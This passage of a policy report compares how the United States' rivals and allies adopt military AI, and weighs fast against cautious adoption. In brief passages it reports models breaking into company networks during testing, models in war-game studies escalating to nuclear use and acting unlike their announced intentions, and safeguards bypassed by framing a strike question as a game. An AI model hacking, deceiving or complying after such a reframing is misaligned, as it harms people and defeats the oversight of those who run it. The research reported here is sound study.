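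French purchasing has been slow for reasons similar to those in the United States. The ministère des Armées admitted in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that ordinary procedures often can't combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. In June the minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which under European law lets France use exceptional purchasing methods. She wants some purchases to take weeks instead of months. The declaration defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force, so an assistant that translates emails may not qualify for these methods.

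The French procurement agency is also reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to open their systems to AI from start-ups and from AMIAD (La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)). Without such a clause, the maker of a warship's combat system can refuse to connect another company's model, or charge heavily for the connection.

The French evidence is good on contracts and intentions but much weaker on results, because most accounts of Arcadia come from officials who want other European countries to adopt it.

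### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence has chosen American firms for much of its data and cloud infrastructure. In September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud and a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years. In December it awarded Palantir a contract of about £240 million without a competition. These deals pay for secure storage and data analysis software, so they are weak evidence of which language models British staff can use.

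The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 also promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, connecting sensors to weapons across the three services. Justel said that Britain was working on an AI-enabled command system similar to Arcadia and discussing how to connect it to Maven. His colleague Colonel Frédéric Vola thought the British concept was well established but said "they don't yet have all the technological building blocks". Vola, a French officer speaking at a press briefing, had talked to the British, but his account of their programme is second-hand.

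In its January 2025 report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric about AI and what it was doing. The committee wanted better digital infrastructure, better data management and more staff with AI skills. The National Audit Office had found similar problems across government in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), with 70% of the public bodies it surveyed describing skills as a barrier. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee added that an estimated 28% of central government systems were out of date. Old systems can limit the use of AI because a model can't summarise maintenance records, for example, if it can't connect to the database that holds them.

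Those findings predate the September 2025 deals, and only the Defence Committee's are specifically about the armed forces. The ministry doesn't appear to have published anything like the Pentagon's user counts, so there is a clear record of what Britain has agreed to buy but almost none of what its people use.

### Israel

Israel's military could expand its use of commercial cloud and AI services without a new purchase when the war in Gaza began in October 2023, because contracts were already in place. The government had signed Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon in 2021, and the military also rented storage and AI services from Microsoft. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported from internal company data that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level just before the 7 October attack. The starting level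 may have been tiny, and the ratio doesn't show what the military used the AI for.

The best-documented limit on that use came from a supplier, Microsoft. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said that its standard terms of service prohibit this type of use. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

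Microsoft checked the newspaper's account against its own financial records, internal documents and messages, because its privacy commitments ruled out opening the customer's files. These records supported parts of the account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian* for reporting based on sources with information "we could not access". Although Microsoft owned the servers and could read its own billing records at any time, it still needed journalists to tell it where to look.

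The cut-off also came late, because the unit, Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the *Guardian* extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from cutting off Israel's access, even for a breach of their terms. If both reports are right, the unit could move to a supplier that, unlike Microsoft, had given up the right to withdraw its service.

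Microsoft's action resembles Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, but Microsoft was enforcing an existing term on servers it controlled, so it could turn the service off. Anthropic was arguing about future uses of a model that it couldn't access once deployed on a classified network. Microsoft also limited the action to specified subscriptions and kept supplying cybersecurity to Israel, which probably made the decision easier for both sides to accept.

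The evidence on this dispute is decent because the supplier confirmed parts of it in writing. Evidence on Israel's wider use of language models is poor and comes mostly from leaks.

### China

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchasing notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still lead, making up 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers.

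CSET's findings are good evidence about China's suppliers but weak evidence about frontier models, because "AI-related" covers far more than chatbots and the period CSET studied ended just before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025.

Later Chinese procurement notices name specific language models. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. CSET researchers have also read requests to deploy models from Alibaba and iFlytek, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions requests for drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems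 for picking targets on land, at sea and in space.

If a naval institute published a request for a DeepSeek-based assistant to answer engineers' questions about ship engines, that would show that someone there wanted one and had permission to ask for it. An award notice a few months later would show that a company had won the work. Neither notice would show that the company delivered the assistant, that it worked, or that any engineer still used it a year later. ChatGPT's slow progress from contract to GenAI.mil is a reason to be cautious about inferring use from such notices.

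The notices can also omit a lot. Secret purchases presumably don't appear in them, and the PLA may not need to buy DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the files. A unit with suitable computers could download them, carry them to an isolated network and run them without a contract or the developer's help. This would avoid several steps that slow American agencies down, including any argument over a usage policy. It is the best reason to think China might be moving faster than its notices suggest.

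China's uptake is difficult to verify from outside. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen, and DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry didn't answer Reuters' questions, according to the version of the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* (2026) uses requests for proposals as a guide to the PLA's "priorities and ambitions", and these documents can't support much more than that.

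Chinese officers and defence researchers describe problems much like those in Washington and London. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed their articles in Chinese journals and found worries about collecting and managing military data, about sensors and networks, and about testing AI well enough for commanders to trust it. Many of the writers thought China was behind the United States. They were mostly writing before ChatGPT, and officers who want a bigger budget have a reason to say their country is behind. But the complaint about data probably still holds, since a better language model can't supply records that a military never kept.

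### Who depends on foreign suppliers?

NATO, Britain and Israel rely on American companies for software or cloud services. France and China have their own language models, but both have depended on American-designed chips. Many of the models that the PLA has asked for, including DeepSeek's, were trained on such chips. Reuters found Chinese military affiliates seeking and using chips from Huawei, a domestic supplier, but that doesn't show that Huawei's chips are good enough to replace American-designed ones.

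France has a similar weakness. Its classified supercomputer for defence AI, Asgard, runs under French control, but Hewlett-Packard designed it and Nvidia made its chips. According to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), the chief of the French defence staff argues that the country can't leave control of its data to China or the United States. France can keep control of its data by running American chips in a French building, but it has no guarantee that it will be able to buy the next generation of chips.

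NATO depends on an American company for the platform itself. Palantir says that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). The claim is plausible, because the software and data are on NATO's own servers. But NATO would still be vulnerable if Palantir stopped sending updates and engineers. Maven might run well at first but become noticeably worse within a year, with security flaws that nobody could fix.

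European governments differ on whether to buy from Palantir. Poland has signed a contract for the company's Maven platform (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar platform. A person familiar with the German plan told Reuters that the candidates wouldn't match Palantir but should do about 80% of what is needed within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European alternative within two years. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, says there is no real European alternative yet and that control over data is the most realistic short-term aim.

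Germany's bet seems reasonable for a country that expects to have a few years. It seems worse for Poland, where the missing 20% could matter sooner. Israel faced the choice more directly in 2025, when one American supplier withdrew and Israel reportedly planned to move to another.

### Who is fastest?

The time from requirement to use is hard to compare because governments start measuring it at different points. The table gives the clearest dates for each case.

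| Case | Starting point | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, GenAI.mil | Order to build the portal | Open to staff after 54 days |
| United States, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Pilot contract, June 2025 | Open to staff after 14 months |
| NATO, Maven | Requirement, about September 2024 | First use expected after 8 months; full capability after 21 |
| France, Mistral | Memorandum, March 2025 | Framework agreement after 9 months |
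| France, Arcadia | Artemis project, 2022 | Field version planned after about 5 years |
| Britain, digital targeting web | Defence review, June 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| Israel, commercial AI | Start of the war, October 2023 | Use up nearly 200-fold within 6 months |
| China, DeepSeek | Release of R1, January 2025 | Dozens of requests by October; date of first use unknown |

Whether an agency buys an existing product or builds a new one seems to explain more of the difference in speed than nationality does. NATO and Israel were quick because they used existing products, and Israel also had the contracts in place. France is slow with Arcadia because it is building the product, but its purchase of Mistral's existing models took about as long as a fast American purchase.

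The public evidence doesn't show that rivals adopt frontier AI faster than the United States. China is the only rival among these cases, and there are no published PLA figures comparable to the American user counts for GenAI.mil and Maven. In a study of contracts from before the chatbot boom, CSET judged Chinese and American military spending on AI to be roughly equal, which would suggest that China is a close competitor but not a faster one. The recent notices show that Chinese units became interested in DeepSeek within months of its release, but not that they adopted it quickly. American units were just as keen on ChatGPT, and most waited years for an approved version.

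China could be ahead without anyone outside knowing, because it has no reason to publish its user numbers and its best models are easy to copy onto a closed network. To show that China is ahead, researchers would need evidence from a later stage of procurement than a tender, such as an acceptance report, a training manual for a particular system, or officers' account of using one in an exercise and what went wrong.

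## Would faster adoption make countries safer?

No study compares the safety of countries that adopted AI at different speeds, so both sides rely on arguments, theories of how technology spreads, and a few experiments. The case for faster adoption is strongest for office work and for government testing of AI models. It is weakest for advice in a crisis, because language models often give different answers to the same question and it is unclear how well officers would catch the bad ones.

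### The case for speed

Supporters of faster military adoption worry mainly about rivals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI for the United States to keep its military lead. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* quotes the plan and warns that a government that fails at adoption will fall behind private companies as well as foreign adversaries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) is less certain. It says the American edge "may depend" on how fast the military adopts new technology. It also says AI may be harder to spread beyond intelligence analysis and decision support, especially in physical machines such as autonomous drones.

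Another argument for faster adoption would hold even if the United States had no rivals. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob (2025) argues that a government that falls far behind AI companies can't oversee them or respond to the dangers their products create. Suppose a company's models write 5,000 pages of safety results overnight, and six engineers at a government office have to read them by hand. The office could have every legal power it needs and still miss a dangerous flaw because nobody reached the page that described it.

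One of the two bad outcomes Vaintrob describes is a collapse of state capacity, in which the government never adopts AI on any scale, becomes too slow to use its powers, and leaves AI companies to regulate themselves. As a fallback, she suggests independent auditors, oversight bodies in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and direct work with the companies on safety.

The other is rushed adoption. Agencies hold back for years, then hurry to adopt AI after a crisis or a conspicuous failure, and skip tests to save time. By then the models are more powerful and fewer companies sell them. Vaintrob therefore wants agencies to start early so that they can adopt AI gradually, whereas Hegseth demands new models within 30 days. She also warns against concentrating on military uses. Her priorities include the civilian offices that control technology exports, defend civilian networks and set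 technical standards.

### Has the gap widened?

In April 2025 Vaintrob expected the gap between government and the private sector to grow, because agencies had too few technical experts, old computer systems and slow purchasing, and officials had little to gain from trying something new. She also pointed out that the same delay leaves an agency further behind as progress speeds up. Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person four hours, this length doubles every six months, and an agency is always a year behind. The agency's model can do one-hour tasks, which puts it three hours behind the best. A year later, the best models can do 16-hour tasks and the agency's can do four-hour tasks, which puts it 12 hours behind.

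Her forecast looks wrong so far, judging by the number of people using AI. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up 69% in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), though clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the rise. Gallup's surveys from late 2025 also showed little difference in AI use between public-sector and private-sector workers. The Pentagon has since opened GenAI.mil.

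Nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed. The federal government posted 318 job advertisements asking for AI skills in 2024, but Brookings counted only 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Pay makes recruitment difficult. Ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

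AI companies also now hold unreleased models far stronger than anything most officials can use. Vaintrob therefore underestimated how many officials would use AI but was probably right about the gap in capability. That gap matters more for oversight, because having a million soldiers draft memos with an older model doesn't help the government understand what a company is training now.

### The case for caution

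Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to AI companies forecasting their own products' risks for the Pentagon, and questions whether they are fit to help design safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. One answer is for the government to build up its own expertise, which Vaintrob and the America First Policy Institute both want. The latter complains that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, lacks a basis in statute and proper funding.

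Fast purchasing also worsens the secrecy that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, because a system may be in daily use before any outsider has read the contract. The removal of Claude showed that dependence on a supplier is hard to undo. Supporters of early adoption can answer that several companies still compete for government business, so agencies have more bargaining power now than they would with only one or two sellers.

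Readers who responded to the Forethought essay online worried that officials who rely on AI for their own work may hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it. One reader thought the government lacked the will to regulate AI more than the competence, and that better software wouldn't change that. Others replied that both can be missing at once, and that officials who use a product understand its faults better. Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies that use more AI regulate it less. The reader who doubted the government's will also feared that its contracts would speed up AI development by enriching the companies. This effect seems minor, since the Pentagon's first payments to them were small.

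The evidence for the worry about civil liberties is firmer. Agencies must report how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses of AI, but Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85% of those already deployed, though this doesn't prove that agencies skipped the tests. Agencies also removed 32 uses from the high-impact category between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, they explained that AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. A program that sorts threats for an FBI field office can fit that description and still largely determine whom agents visit first.

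Finally, faster adoption in one country may push others to adopt AI less carefully. Vaintrob concedes this risk, and there is little evidence either way. Chinese units were asking for tools based on DeepSeek's models before GenAI.mil opened, so its launch didn't prompt those requests.

### How military technology spreads

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies this theory to AI and uses the aircraft carrier as a warning. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw the planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and realised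 that a carrier could be a floating airfield able to launch its own attacks.

On this theory, AI that helps people do their existing jobs should spread easily. Horowitz gave Project Maven as an example in 2018, because software that watches drone video doesn't threaten any prestigious career. Maven's growth since then fits the prediction, and a chatbot that drafts memos threatens even fewer careers. By the same reasoning, swarms of cheap drones should spread less easily, because they could displace the fighter pilots who dominate the Air Force.

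Commercial technology also reaches rivals quickly. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects this to limit the first-mover advantage in most areas. If so, GenAI.mil would give the United States little lasting lead, because other countries can buy or download a similar chatbot. A lasting lead would require changing how the military works, and an order to log in every day doesn't change that.

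Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI to electricity in *Engines of Power*. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate innovations, after a long delay, and partly by making the wider economy more productive. Such a technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base. In an interview with Asia Experts Forum (*Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*), Ding stresses ordinary engineering skills, including those taught at community colleges, and says the United States is better placed than China to develop them. By this reasoning, a fall in federal hiring of AI specialists matters far more than ChatGPT's late arrival on GenAI.mil.

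Both theories suggest that a few months' delay is rarely decisive. They may fit AI less well than earlier technologies such as electricity, because AI already writes much of the software needed to install it. Hacking is probably the clearest case where a short delay could be decisive. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's network gives its owner an immediate advantage, which may disappear once the enemy gets the same model and repairs the flaws.

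### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still help write the list of options those people see. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models would recommend. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

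In the escalation scenarios, the Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might be bias or a fair guess at how North Korea would act.

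These scenarios have no correct answers, so the percentages can't show that a model is too aggressive. The more useful finding is that all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who asked once would get a confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play against each other as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's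 random accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Part of the gap between 1.9% and 86% arises because the two studies count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon at least once in about a quarter of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, in which an opponent keeps escalating and one side has to win.

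The language and framing of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models had to make the last move in a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese rather than English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the researcher presented the scenario as an academic game. A safeguard that depends on recognising the subject may therefore fail when a planner calls the exercise a game.

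*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2024 war game in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Newer results suggest that the problem persists in better models. They don't show that a human staff would do better, because neither of the large 2026 studies gave the same scenarios to people.

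### Officers with and without AI advice

The US Air Force has compared people with AI in its DASH planning experiments. In the second experiment, held in 2025, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general saying some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as the people.

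The AI tools did much better in the third experiment. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This is good evidence that software can beat people at a well-defined planning task. But the experiment compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) points out. The organisers also added weather effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them.

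Henley reports that operators trusted the tools more as they used them. This extra trust is good only if they also learned to tell when the tools were wrong, and the account doesn't measure whether they did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) did measure it in *What is Human in Judgment?* They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet answered within seconds, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst that was sometimes wrong, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

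| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also paid attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been thoroughly tested. But the civilians were almost guessing during practice, so accepting help was more reasonable for them. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't show that military training caused it, partly because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

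Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, far more often. Supporters of faster adoption have a point, because distrust can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In the experiment, however, some participants may have rejected the advice simply because they were confident in their first answer.

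Better software won't necessarily fix either mistake. Earlier research found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Does office work prepare people for war?

Supporters and critics of early adoption disagree less about using AI for routine paperwork, such as memos, than about what that use leads to. Few critics object to a sergeant using a chatbot for a training plan. Supporters expect the sergeant to learn how models fail while mistakes do little harm, and to use that knowledge later when a mistake could kill someone. Critics fear that the sergeant will get used to accepting the model's output without checking it.

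The research so far supports the critics more on this point. A 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn across nine countries found that trust in machines does not fall steadily with experience, and that people who know a little about AI can be more prone to overtrust than those who know a lot. Among the cadets and civilians, familiarity with AI had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. General experience with AI therefore doesn't seem to be what made the cadets more careful.

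Training for a particular task looks more promising. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested how well 32 intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones, across 2,544 judgements, and found that training helped. The sample was small, but the result fits what happened with Maven, where soldiers who practised on the system learned when to distrust it. Someone who drafts a training plan with a chatbot seldom gets such clear feedback, because it is hard to tell a mediocre paragraph from a good one.

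Office use can still help an agency in other ways, by showing where its data is disorganised, giving purchasing staff practice, and producing a few enthusiasts who can teach others. These benefits don't depend on using AI for targeting, so an agency could adopt it quickly for paperwork and still require separate practice that includes wrong AI answers before anyone uses it to choose a target.

The Pentagon could find out whether office experience carries over. Its AI courses had a waiting list in June, so it could hand out places by lottery, let the winners use GenAI.mil for three months, and then give everyone on the list the aircraft test.
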